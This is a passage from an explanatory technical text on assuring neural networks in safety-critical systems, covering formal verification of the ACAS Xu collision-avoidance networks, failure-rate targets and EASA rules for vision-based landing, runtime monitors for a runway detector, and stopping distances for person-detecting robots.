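Here vₒ and vᵢ are the speeds of the drone and the intruder, s₀ is the score for clear of conflict, and s₁ to s₄ are the scores for the four turns. In words, if a fast intruder is about 500 metres away, within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the drone, clear of conflict must not have the lowest score, so the network has to advise a turn.

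Testers could try millions of inputs in this range and still miss one that violates the requirement, so a solver searches for a violation instead. It combines the network's equations, the limits on the inputs and the condition that s₀ is the lowest score, which is the opposite of the required result. Any values that satisfy all three are a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exist, the requirement holds for every input in the range.

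The hidden nodes make this difficult. Each one calculates a weighted sum x of values from the previous layer and passes on max(0, x), a function called ReLU. If the network contained only weighted sums, the solver could use the simplex algorithm, a standard and efficient method for linear equations and inequalities. But each ReLU node passes on either x or zero, so 300 nodes have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these two cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

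A toy network with one input x and two hidden nodes, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), shows how the cases work. Its output is the sum of the two nodes, and the requirement is that the output must not exceed 1 when x is between −1 and 1. The solver looks for an output above 1. If x is zero or positive, the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the output is −x, which is also at most 1. Neither case allows an output above 1, so the requirement holds. If the limit were 0.5, the solver would find a counterexample such as x = 0.8.

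Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, avoids most of the cases. It allows a node's sum and output to be inconsistent temporarily, then repairs the mismatch, and splits the problem in two only after five repairs to the same node. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each node can take. Once it has shown that a node's sum must be positive, for example, it can discard the zero case. After Reluplex had split on about 10% of the nodes, this narrowing often determined which case applied to each of the others.

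| Requirement | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | 45 | Held on 41, undecided on 4 |
| 2. Same situation: clear of conflict does not have the worst score | 36 | Held on 1, failed on 35 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not clear of conflict | 42 | Held |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly than the drone: not clear of conflict | 42 | Held |
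| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Held |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Held |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Undecided |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Failed |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | 1 | Held |
| 10. Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Held |

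Reluplex proved the requirement in 130 of the 171 combinations of requirement and network, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on five. The 41 proofs of the first requirement took about 110 hours in total.

The counterexample to the eighth requirement was an input for which the network disagreed with the table, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it. They accepted the 35 failures of the second requirement, which reflected the networks' strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is 17 kilometres away. Accepting these failures is reasonable if the only consequence is an unnecessary turn, but it means that the second requirement expressed an expectation about good behaviour rather than a condition for safety.

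### Why the ten requirements do not add up to safety

The third requirement held on all 42 networks, but it does little to protect the drone. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they come within 500 feet in less than 0.7 seconds. In that time, a strong turn changes the drone's heading by about two degrees. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they will have a near mid-air collision whatever the network advises. If they will stay vertically separated for another five seconds, they pass safely without turning. The requirement is still a useful check, because a network that reported clear of conflict here would have learned something badly wrong.

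It also covers only about one forty-millionth of the networks' input space by volume. The seventh requirement covers the whole input range of one network but concerns unnecessary turns.

Even a complete set of such requirements would cover only one advisory at a time, but whether the drone collides depends on a sequence of advisories. A second after the drone starts to turn, the situation has changed, and another of the 45 networks may advise the opposite turn. A proof of safety therefore has to include the movement of both aircraft as well as the networks. This kind of proof is called *closed-loop verification*.

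### Working backwards from a near miss

Bak and Tran attempted such a proof under favourable assumptions. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the drone also keeps a constant speed and follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and the sensors make no errors. A real system will face harder conditions, so it should at least be safe under these assumptions.

They also round positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so they can run the networks on each one instead of reasoning about ReLU nodes. In their first attempt, they divided all the near-miss states into 1,267,200 small sets. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept only the states in which the networks would have issued the advisory that led there. They repeated this step, going back one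 second at a time. If no earlier states remain, nothing can lead to that near miss. If they reach a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, they have found an encounter that the system should have handled from the start but did not.

The search usually found such an encounter in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the encounters on the original networks without rounding, and near misses occurred there too.

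In one encounter between a slow drone and a fast intruder, the networks advise a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the near miss still happens. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range. That shouldn't be necessary, at least for a head-on encounter. With the drone flying at 100 feet per second and the intruder at 1,200, the aircraft take about 46 seconds to get from the edge of the range to 500 feet apart. A steady strong turn moves the drone 500 feet sideways in about 14 seconds.

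In a more worrying case, the intruder approaches from behind while the drone is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the networks turn the drone back into it. Without ACAS Xu, this near miss wouldn't have happened. Developers often judge collision-avoidance systems by how much they reduce the total number of near misses across many simulated encounters. As with Koopman and Widen's example of road deaths, that total can improve even when the system creates new danger in particular cases.

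In a third encounter, lasting 159 seconds, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near miss. At that moment the intruder crosses the line directly behind the drone, and the angle θ jumps from −π to π although neither aircraft has moved abruptly. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. Developers could remove it by giving the networks the sine and cosine of the angle, which change smoothly.

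The proof did succeed for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million sets of near-miss states. However, it applies only to the version with rounded inputs, and few drones can reach 1,000 feet per second (about 1,100 km/h). At 964 feet per second, Bak and Tran found another near miss with the original networks.

The networks come from an early prototype, so these results don't show that a system in service is unsafe. It is also unclear whether compression caused the near misses, because the table might have issued the same advisories.

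### What 150 million simulations missed

Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size under their own assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 near misses on average. When the vertical separation was shrinking, only about one batch in 14 would contain a near miss.

The simulations showed that the networks were unsafe, but wrongly suggested that the danger was limited to lower speeds. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, no drone in a simulated near miss flew faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a case at 882. When their vertical separation was shrinking, the figures were 343 and 964. A manufacturer relying on the simulations might have set a minimum speed of 500 feet per second and believed this excluded the danger. Missing such cases matters particularly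 in aviation, where target rates for dangerous failures are very low.

### The table as a safety net

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, by Damour and colleagues, proposes a hybrid design intended to compress the table while preserving safety. Developers compare the networks with the table across preset ranges of inputs. The drone uses a network where they can verify that it reproduces the table well enough, and uses the table as a *safety net* for the remaining inputs. It therefore has to carry only part of the table. For example, if the developers could not verify the networks for 1% of a 2-gigabyte table, the safety net would need about 20 megabytes.

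This is a form of *runtime assurance*, in which a system can fall back to a simpler, trusted controller. It is also called the *simplex architecture* (unrelated to the simplex algorithm). The usual version switches to the trusted controller when danger gets too close. It must switch early enough that the trusted controller can still avoid a near miss for the rest of the encounter, whatever the complex controller does before the next check.

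The margin has to be large for ACAS Xu because it issues one advisory per second, and two aircraft can get up to 2,400 feet closer in that time. Sensor errors and switching delays increase the margin needed. Engineers could find the latest safe moment to switch by applying a backward calculation like Bak and Tran's to the trusted controller.

The switch in the hybrid design depends on how well the network matches the table, not directly on the distance to danger. If the network gives exactly the table's advisory wherever it is in control, the drone flies as it would with the table alone, and any proof about the table also applies to the hybrid. A looser match might allow any advisory that the table gives for a neighbouring point on its grid. The drone's path could then gradually diverge from the path under the table alone, and developers would have to verify the combination in closed loop.

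Even matching the table exactly makes the drone only as safe as the table. The developers weighed the probability of collision against unnecessary alerts when they optimised the table's scores, so near misses can still occur. The table's advantage is that engineers can inspect it entry by entry. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* presents the evidence for ACAS Xu as an assurance case, using reusable patterns of argument. These patterns are meant to meet a standard for machine learning in aviation that the working group EUROCAE WG-114/SAE G-34 was then drafting.

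### What solvers could prove by 2026

An annual competition tracks progress in neural-network verification. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools in the 2026 competition.

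The 2026 competition included Katz and colleagues' ten requirements and tested the first four on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 problems. Three tools solved every problem within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving that the requirement held in 139 and finding counterexamples in 47. The 186 problems included the five cases that Reluplex had left undecided.

One of the three, Vibecheck, came second overall. Bak and his colleague Doug Wehbe built it in two months with the AI programming assistant Claude Code. People may reasonably hesitate to trust a proof from a program that an AI wrote, but Vibecheck is not on the organisers' list of tools that gave incorrect results.

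Some tools written by people also gave incorrect results. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, had one, and two established tools had 94 and 58. These counts include missing counterexamples. Rounding errors in computer arithmetic are one cause, and Katz and colleagues had already acknowledged that Reluplex could not rule them out. It is easy to check a counterexample by running the network on it, but harder to check a claim that none exists. The organisers eventually want to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program could check.

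α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, but only 38 of 60 in a set that included deliberately difficult cases for image classifiers. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. Solvers are now used on networks much larger than small controllers, but the requirements they check for image classifiers are much weaker than those for controllers.

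### Why camera images are harder

In ACAS Xu, "the intruder is straight ahead" is a condition on two or three inputs. The inputs to a network that processes camera images are pixel brightness values. Engineers could write the requirement "if the image contains a stop sign, the network detects it", but they can't express its first half as limits on those inputs, because nobody has a formula for all the pixel values that show a stop sign.

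Most researchers therefore start from a single image with a known label. They require the network to give the same answer as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount, a property called *local robustness*. One of the 2026 benchmarks applies this to German traffic signs. It uses three photographs for each of three networks and sets the largest allowed change in a pixel value at between 1 and 15 on a scale of 0 to 255.

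Such a proof rules out some surprising errors, but it covers only images close to the chosen photographs. Thick fog or ivy over a sign changes many pixels by far more than 15. The proof also can't establish a detection rate, such as Hawkins's 95% of frames, because the rate depends on which images the car will encounter.

Training networks so that solvers can prove more about them makes them less accurate. One classifier that Ladner and colleagues describe, trained to tolerate pixel changes of 2 out of 255, classified 83.5% of small test pictures correctly, and solvers could prove the result robust for 66%. A network of the same design trained to tolerate changes of 8 classified 57.2% correctly, and solvers could prove the result robust for 35.5%.

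Another benchmark uses camera movements, which are closer to what happens on the road. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second.

Bak and Tran's rounding doesn't help with images either. Even for images of 64 by 64 pixels, with each pixel either black or white, the network would have to be run on 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible images. A closed-loop proof would also need a model of which image the camera records in each position.

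Some researchers use a second neural network, which generates images, as that model. In one benchmark, the generator receives a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the picture, and the solver checks whether the estimate is close enough. The combined network has only five inputs, as the ACAS Xu networks do, and the two best tools each settled 20 of the 21 problems, 12 of them by finding counterexamples. But such a proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and the solver cannot check whether these include the glare or fog that a real camera would record.

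## A camera that finds the runway: rare failures and limits on use

Solvers can prove little about a network that processes camera images, so engineers have to measure how often it fails. Aviation permits only failure rates so low that they are hard to measure. This problem affects *vision-based landing*, in which a camera films the approach, a neural network finds the runway in each image, and a conventional program calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway appears. Such a system could help at airports without radio guidance for landing, or when satellite navigation fails. The crew can notice at once if the network finds no runway, but if it marks a taxiway instead, the program gives them a wrong position that looks normal.

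### Failure classes and the rule of three

Aviation authorities classify *failure conditions*, the effects of failures on an aircraft and its occupants, by severity. European and American guidance for large passenger aircraft sets a limit for each class.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour | Assurance level | Failure-free test hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D | 3,000 |
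| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 3 billion |

The *development assurance level* sets how rigorous development must be, like the ASIL in cars, except that A is the strictest grade. The class of a failure depends on how the crew uses the system. A wrong position may be a minor failure if the pilots only use the camera as a cross-check in clear daylight. If an autopilot follows the same wrong position to the ground and nobody checks it, everyone on board could die.

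The last column comes from the *rule of three*. If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without a failure, testers can rule out with 95% confidence any p that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The upper bound on p therefore satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. A single failure during the test raises it to about 4.7/n.

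To show that a system meets the target for catastrophic failures, one aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without a break or a failure. Counting landings instead of flying time helps somewhat. If an average flight lasts two hours, the target allows two failures in a billion landings, and testers need 1.5 billion landings without one. At an assumed 40 million airline flights a year, that is every airline landing in the world for nearly 40 years. Testers would also have to restart the count whenever developers retrained the network. Simulators can run faster than real time, but simulated landings count only if rare conditions appear in them about as often as in real flight.

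Engineers avoid having to test hardware for three billion hours by combining independent parts. Two independent channels that each fail once in 31,600 hours fail together about once in a billion hours, and each needs only 95,000 failure-free hours of testing. Two copies of one network aren't independent, because they make the same mistakes. If the two channels shared 1% of their failures, the joint failure rate would be about 300 times too high.

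### From a system target to a score for the network

Aviation guidelines don't use failure rates for software. Instead, developers follow a process for finding and correcting errors, and the assurance level determines how rigorous it has to be. This works poorly for neural networks because an inspector can't trace a missed runway to a wrong line of code. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), Ganesh Pai, who works for the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center, therefore proposes giving learned components a target failure rate, as engineers do for hardware.

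Since a network with fixed weights repeats its mistakes, chance enters only through the images it receives. Pai defines the network's failure probability as

Pr(failure) = Σₓ w(x)·Pr(x),

where w(x) is 1 if the network gets image x wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The result depends on where the aircraft flies. If a network fails whenever the sun stands low behind the runway, its failure probability rises when an airline adds evening flights to a west-facing runway, although nobody has changed the network.

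Pai's own example is a system that uses a camera to look for No Entry signs while the aircraft taxies, and warns the pilots if they approach one. The pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so a missing warning counts as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into larger ones, gives the learned component a share of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai assumes two signs per flight, so the limit per sign is half that, 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000.

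The system has time for 12 images before it must warn the pilots. That fits the other figures: at 15.4 metres per second, three seconds of reaction time and braking at 6 metres per second squared take up 66 of the 85 metres at which detection has to begin, which leaves 1.2 seconds. The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of the 12 images, so it fails if the network misses seven or more. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, then

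Pr(no warning) = Σᵢ₌₇¹² C(12, i)·pⁱ·(1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at p = 0.124. Pai leaves a margin and requires a miss rate of at most 10% per image, for which the formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁵. An earlier analysis by other researchers had used a rougher formula and allowed 19% misses with five detections out of 12. Pai's formula puts the failure rate for that combination at about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit.

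Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality to decide how many test images are enough. The inequality bounds the probability that a measured error rate differs from the true one by more than a tolerance ε. To keep that probability at or below δ, testers need at least ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) independent images. With ε = 0.012 (half the margin between 10% and 12.4%) and δ = 0.001, they need at least 26,393 images.

The 10% limit per image is enough only if misses on successive images are independent, and Hawkins's stop signs raised the same difficulty. If a network's misses all fell on one sign in ten, it would meet that limit but overlook 500 times as many signs as the target allows. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but answers that the assumption serves only to set the requirements, and that testers must check all of them, including the limit for whole signs, on realistic sequences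 of images. This is a fair answer, but it means that the assurance comes mainly from testing the limit for whole signs. By the rule of three, that test needs about 15,000 encounters with signs, or 7,500 flights, without a single failure, which is feasible for a minor failure condition.

For a catastrophic failure, the formula would dangerously understate the risk. With the same vote among 12 images, a network that missed the runway in 2% of images would appear to fail less than once in a billion approaches. This figure isn't credible, because it again assumes that the misses are independent.

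Pai also assumes that the camera works and that no image gets lost or corrupted. The analysis leaves out false alarms because it assumes that nothing else at the airport resembles a No Entry sign. It also depends on the test images representing the conditions of use and on those conditions staying stable for as long as the target applies.

### Two domains and a limit on use

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, on how it expects to approve learned components. A Level 1 system assists a person, who makes all the decisions. A Level 2 system can also choose and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it.

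EASA uses the term *operational domain* for the operating conditions of the whole system, such as where and in what weather an aircraft may use its landing camera. It uses ODD for the conditions of the learned component alone, whereas the UN rules for cars apply that term to a complete feature. The ODD refines the system's conditions in enough detail for developers to select training data and monitor the inputs in flight. EASA also expects developers to record where the permitted range of one quantity depends on another.

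*Learning assurance* is EASA's extension of the development process for conventional software. Developers have to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". For a landing camera, such errors could include training images with a box drawn around the wrong runway, or a training set without snow-covered airports. Correcting them doesn't guarantee a good detector, so developers also have to show that the component reaches a specified level of performance on data it has not seen before.

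EASA will at first accept components trained by supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, only at level C or below, and components trained without labels only at level D. Elsewhere in aviation, engineers can sometimes lower a part's level because an independent part backs it up, but EASA does not allow this for learned components. It also requires the network's weights to stay fixed in service.

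EASA justifies the limit by citing a lack of experience and accepted methods for the stricter levels. The rule of three suggests a similar limit, since a manufacturer could conceivably collect the 300,000 failure-free hours that correspond to level C, but hardly the 30 million for level B. A landing camera can therefore start as an aid to pilots who can see the runway themselves, while an autopilot that depends on the camera alone would have to wait.

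### The draft rules and the pilots' objection

EASA began to turn this guidance into formal specifications with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA says the proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and provides a framework that could later extend to other areas of aviation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, developers would have to define the operational domain, show that their data represent it, keep training and test data separate, and monitor performance in service. As with cars, they would have to retrain networks offline and release them as controlled updates.

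The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or trace how they reach their results. It wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system, with people keeping sole authority over decisions. It also warned that an AI system may produce a made-up answer at the edge of its operational design domain (ODD) without alerting the crew.

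In the same article, though not in direct reply, EASA pointed to requirements for explainability and for designs that help operators understand a system's limits and intervene. It also cited the initial cap on criticality and the ban on learning in service. These measures only partly meet the objection, because EASA concedes in its concept paper that developers may not always be able to open the "black box" and will then have to reduce the remaining risk by other means, whereas the pilots would exclude such a system.

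For a landing camera used in clear weather, the pilots' condition seems too strict. A display can show the network's box on the camera image, and a pilot can see whether the box encloses the runway without knowing how the network found it. But this only works while somebody is checking. The warning about the edge of the ODD is harder to answer, because explaining how the network works doesn't alert the crew when it is operating outside the conditions it was trained for.

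The proposal appeared on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation, so it was due to end in February 2026. An NPA is a draft for comment and does not bind manufacturers. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported that EASA planned a second one for 2026 to build the general framework into the existing rules for each area of aviation. Until formal rules apply, EASA can use the concept paper in individual certification projects.

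The working group EUROCAE WG-114/SAE G-34 is writing a matching process standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The group had not published its work when Pai wrote in 2025, so he could not compare his method with it. Such a standard would give manufacturers and authorities an agreed list of evidence, but it could not reduce the three billion hours.

### From flight conditions to image properties

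*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies operating conditions that Cappi and colleagues developed for vision-based landing. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres), on a descent angle between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, and no more than 4 degrees to the side. These distances and angles imply an altitude between roughly 6 and 370 metres. The conditions also limit the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, and no second runway may fit the same conditions. The landing must take place in daylight and clear weather.

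A network receives pixels rather than quantities such as altitude, so Cappi and colleagues project these quantities into the image. The table illustrates this, assuming a runway 45 metres wide and a camera with a 60-degree field of view and images 2,000 pixels wide.

| Condition in flight | Corresponding image property |
|---|---|
| Distance from 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres | The near end of the runway is between about 525 and 14 pixels wide |
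| Descent angle from 2.2 to 3.8 degrees | The point the aircraft is heading for lies about 65 to 115 pixels below the horizon |
| Roll of up to 10 degrees | The horizon tilts by up to 10 degrees |
| Visibility of at least 7 kilometres | The runway keeps at least 10% of its contrast at the greatest distance |

The last row replaces "clear weather" with a condition a tester can check, using the same fog formula as the stop-sign example. Properties like these also show whether a training set matches the domain. When Dario and colleagues checked a public collection of 12,212 synthetic landing images against the limits on position and attitude, only 7,868 (64%) fell inside, and they discarded the rest. They could not check the weather because the collection does not record it.

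### A domain derived from recorded data

Experts may not know every combination of conditions that occurs in service. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, start from recordings instead. All four authors work at the German Aerospace Center. Their method, published in January 2026, treats each recorded situation as a point in a space whose axes are quantities such as speed and altitude. It surrounds each point xᵢ with a bell-shaped function αᵢ that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. The functions are wide where recordings lie close together and narrow around isolated points. A new situation x gets the score

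α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))·(1 − α₂(x))·…·(1 − α_N(x)).

If a situation gets 0.6 and 0.5 from two recordings and almost nothing from the others, its score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The situation belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. Developers use held-back recordings to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar situations, for example 10%. If they know of situations that must stay outside the domain, the method narrows the nearby functions until those situations score low enough.

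Christensen and colleagues tested this on collision avoidance, where they knew the true domain. They used 622,110 recorded situations for a system that advises pilots to climb or descend and 385,925 for one that advises turns. More than 99% of the test situations that the method accepted were inside the true domain. But it accepted only 59% of the situations in the first system's domain and 46% in the second's, because the recordings included no situations from large parts of either domain.

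A simpler method draws the tightest convex boundary around all the recordings, but that also encloses any gaps between them. In one test, the researchers removed the recordings from a region and declared it off limits. The convex boundary wrongly accepted 55% of the situations there, while the new method accepted 4%. When the researchers added examples from the forbidden region, that 4% fell to 0.6%.

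Christensen and colleagues point out that the resulting domain shows where data are plentiful, not where flying is safe. If crews often land into low sun, the domain will include those landings even if the network does badly on them, and it may exclude a rare but harmless approach to a remote airfield. The method is most useful for finding gaps in a domain written by experts, since it can reveal that hardly any recordings cover a permitted combination of conditions.

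### Three kinds of monitor

A declared domain protects people only if something detects when the aircraft has left it. The system can also fail inside its domain, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) explains using traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car made for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside the domain but may hardly appear in the training data. The network may also fail to learn a sign that the training data do include.

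Dario and colleagues assign a separate monitor to each of these problems. The *domain monitor* compares the aircraft's position and attitude, which it gets from other sensors, with the declared limits. The *out-of-distribution monitor* looks for images unlike the training data. It measures brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are), and rejects an image if any of these is extreme by the standards of the training set. The *model monitor* examines values in the network's last layer before its output. It rejects a detection if they fall outside the ranges seen when the network was right. (Hodge and colleagues use "out-of-distribution detection" for all three tasks, so the same term may describe quite different monitors.)

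In the landing study of April 2026, Dario and colleagues trained a small detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They used different runways for training and testing because images of the same runway are too similar to count as independent. A detection had to overlap the true box with an IoU of at least 0.7. This is stricter than the usual 0.5, but a distance estimate based on the size of the box could still be 20% too long.

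The detector made an error on 20.2% of the test images. Dario and colleagues also report that it found 78.1% of the runways. With one runway per image, that would mean errors on at least 21.9% of the images, so the two figures may come from different settings. The table's figures are percentages of the test images, except in the last column.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
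|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Model | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| Domain and model | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors together catch nearly half of the errors. They also note that the combined gain is almost the sum of the separate gains, which they take as evidence that the monitors complement each other. The last column, calculated from their results, is less encouraging, because the monitors together reject about 41% of all images, yet the error rate on the images they accept is almost as high as before. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught 8.2 percentage points of errors, and the monitors caught 9.7. Only the model monitor is clearly better than chance on its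 own, with an error rate of 38% on the images it rejects.

The domain monitor is still useful. It enforces the conditions for which the manufacturer has evidence, although the detector may well work outside them by luck. Engineers can also verify the monitor's simple rules in the usual way, but it should not get credit for finding the network's mistakes.

The researchers then degraded the images with fog, blur, noise and excess brightness. The domain monitor can't detect such changes because they don't alter the aircraft's position. The results of the other two monitors varied widely, as these examples show, again in percentages of all images.

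| Degradation | Errors by the detector | Caught by out-of-distribution monitor | Correct results it rejected | Caught by model monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 |
| Light noise | 31.9 | 31.9 | 67.9 | 3.9 |
| Strong noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 |

Under noise, the out-of-distribution monitor catches every error because it rejects almost every image. That is reasonable when the noise is strong, but when it is light, the monitor rejects the output of a detector that is still right two times out of three. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such degradation is rare, which may be true of a faulty camera but hardly of fog. Under frosted-glass blur, by contrast, the detector's errors nearly double and each monitor catches less than a fifth of them, presumably because the blur leaves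 the four measured properties within their normal ranges.

The detector was small, the monitors were simple and all the images were synthetic, so better performance should be possible. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors which reject so many correct results are not ready for safety-critical use.

### Rejection on final approach

The system needs a fallback for when the monitor rejects an image. At 70 metres per second, an aircraft crosses the landing domain in about 77 seconds. Near the start, the crew can ignore a few rejected images or switch to other guidance. Later they may have to abort the landing and climb away, a routine manoeuvre that uses fuel and adds traffic at a busy airport. If the crew had to abort after a single rejected image, a monitor that rejects 31% of images despite correct results would make landing almost impossible. As with the stop-sign camera, developers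 have to limit the number of rejections in a row, and the limit has to leave the aircraft enough height to climb away.

A monitor also doesn't remove the need for evidence about rare failures. Suppose the network gives a wrong position once in 100,000 landings and the target is one undetected error in a billion landings. The monitor may then miss only one error in 10,000. To demonstrate this by the rule of three, testers would need the monitor to catch all of 30,000 wrong positions, which would take three billion landings to collect. Testers can create errors faster by degrading images artificially, but the result depends on which degradation they choose. The out-of-distribution monitor caught all the errors under noise but less than a sixth of those under medium frosted-glass blur.

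## Person detection around industrial machines and robots

A factory robot can usually stop where it is, which is a simpler fallback than an aircraft has on final approach. Factories have relied on this for decades, using light curtains and laser scanners that cut a machine's drive when something comes too close. Engineers can calculate how often these devices fail. A camera with a learned detector could do more, such as distinguish a person from a pallet, but it has to satisfy rules written for devices without training data.

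### The protective stop as a safety function

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the unchanged Indian edition of the international technical report TR 5469, contains a worked example of a mobile robot with such a detector. Cameras around the robot send images to a neural network, which estimates the distance to the surface shown in each pixel. Conventional software builds a three-dimensional view from these estimates and triggers a *protective stop* if anything is too close. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2024), the final draft of a standard for industrial robots, lists this automatic stop separately from the normal stop and the emergency stop, which a person triggers.

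The example has no speeds or limits. With assumed figures for a warehouse robot, the requirement could look like this:

| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Level indoor floor, normal lighting, adults who walk |
| Hazard | A 300-kilogram robot moving at up to 1.5 metres per second |
| Detection distance | Any person within 5 metres |
| Reaction time | At most 0.5 seconds from the person coming within 5 metres to the start of braking |
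| Safe state | Standing still with the brakes on until nobody is within 5 metres |
| Permitted dangerous failures | Fewer than one per million hours of operation |

The safe state has to include the wait before the robot moves again, because the robotaxis in San Francisco and Austin stopped and then moved too soon.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) points out that a protective device can also be dangerous when it does act. For example, a robot may correctly detect a person but brake so hard that its load slides off and injures somebody. Designers therefore have to limit the braking force, which lengthens the stopping distance.

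### How far away the robot has to notice a person

The 5 metres come from a sum that the machine-safety standards ISO 13855 and ISO/TS 15066 use in similar forms. The robot must come to rest before the person reaches it, even if the two are heading straight for each other:

S = vₕ·(tᵣ + tₛ) + vᵣ·tᵣ + vᵣ²/2a + C + Z

Here vₕ is the person's speed, vᵣ the robot's speed, tᵣ the reaction time, a the deceleration and tₛ = vᵣ/a the braking time. C allows for parts of the body that the detector may not register, and Z for errors in measuring distance. The standards assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. The table assumes a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, so the robot brakes for one second.

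| Contribution | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.5 + 1.0) | 2.40 |
| The robot travels before it brakes | 1.5 × 0.5 | 0.75 |
| The robot travels while it brakes | 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) | 0.75 |
| An outstretched arm | assumed | 0.85 |
| Error in the measured distance | assumed | 0.20 |
| Total | | 4.95 |

Nearly half of the distance comes from the person's own movement. Running at 3 metres per second adds another 2.1 metres, so the conditions have to mention walking. But people run in warehouses, and under Guide 51 running would probably count as reasonably foreseeable.

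Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 31 centimetres to the distance at which the robot has to detect a person. To reduce false alarms, developers may require the person to appear in three successive images before the robot stops. At ten images a second, this takes 0.2 seconds longer than acting on the first image, so the robot has to detect people 62 centimetres farther away.

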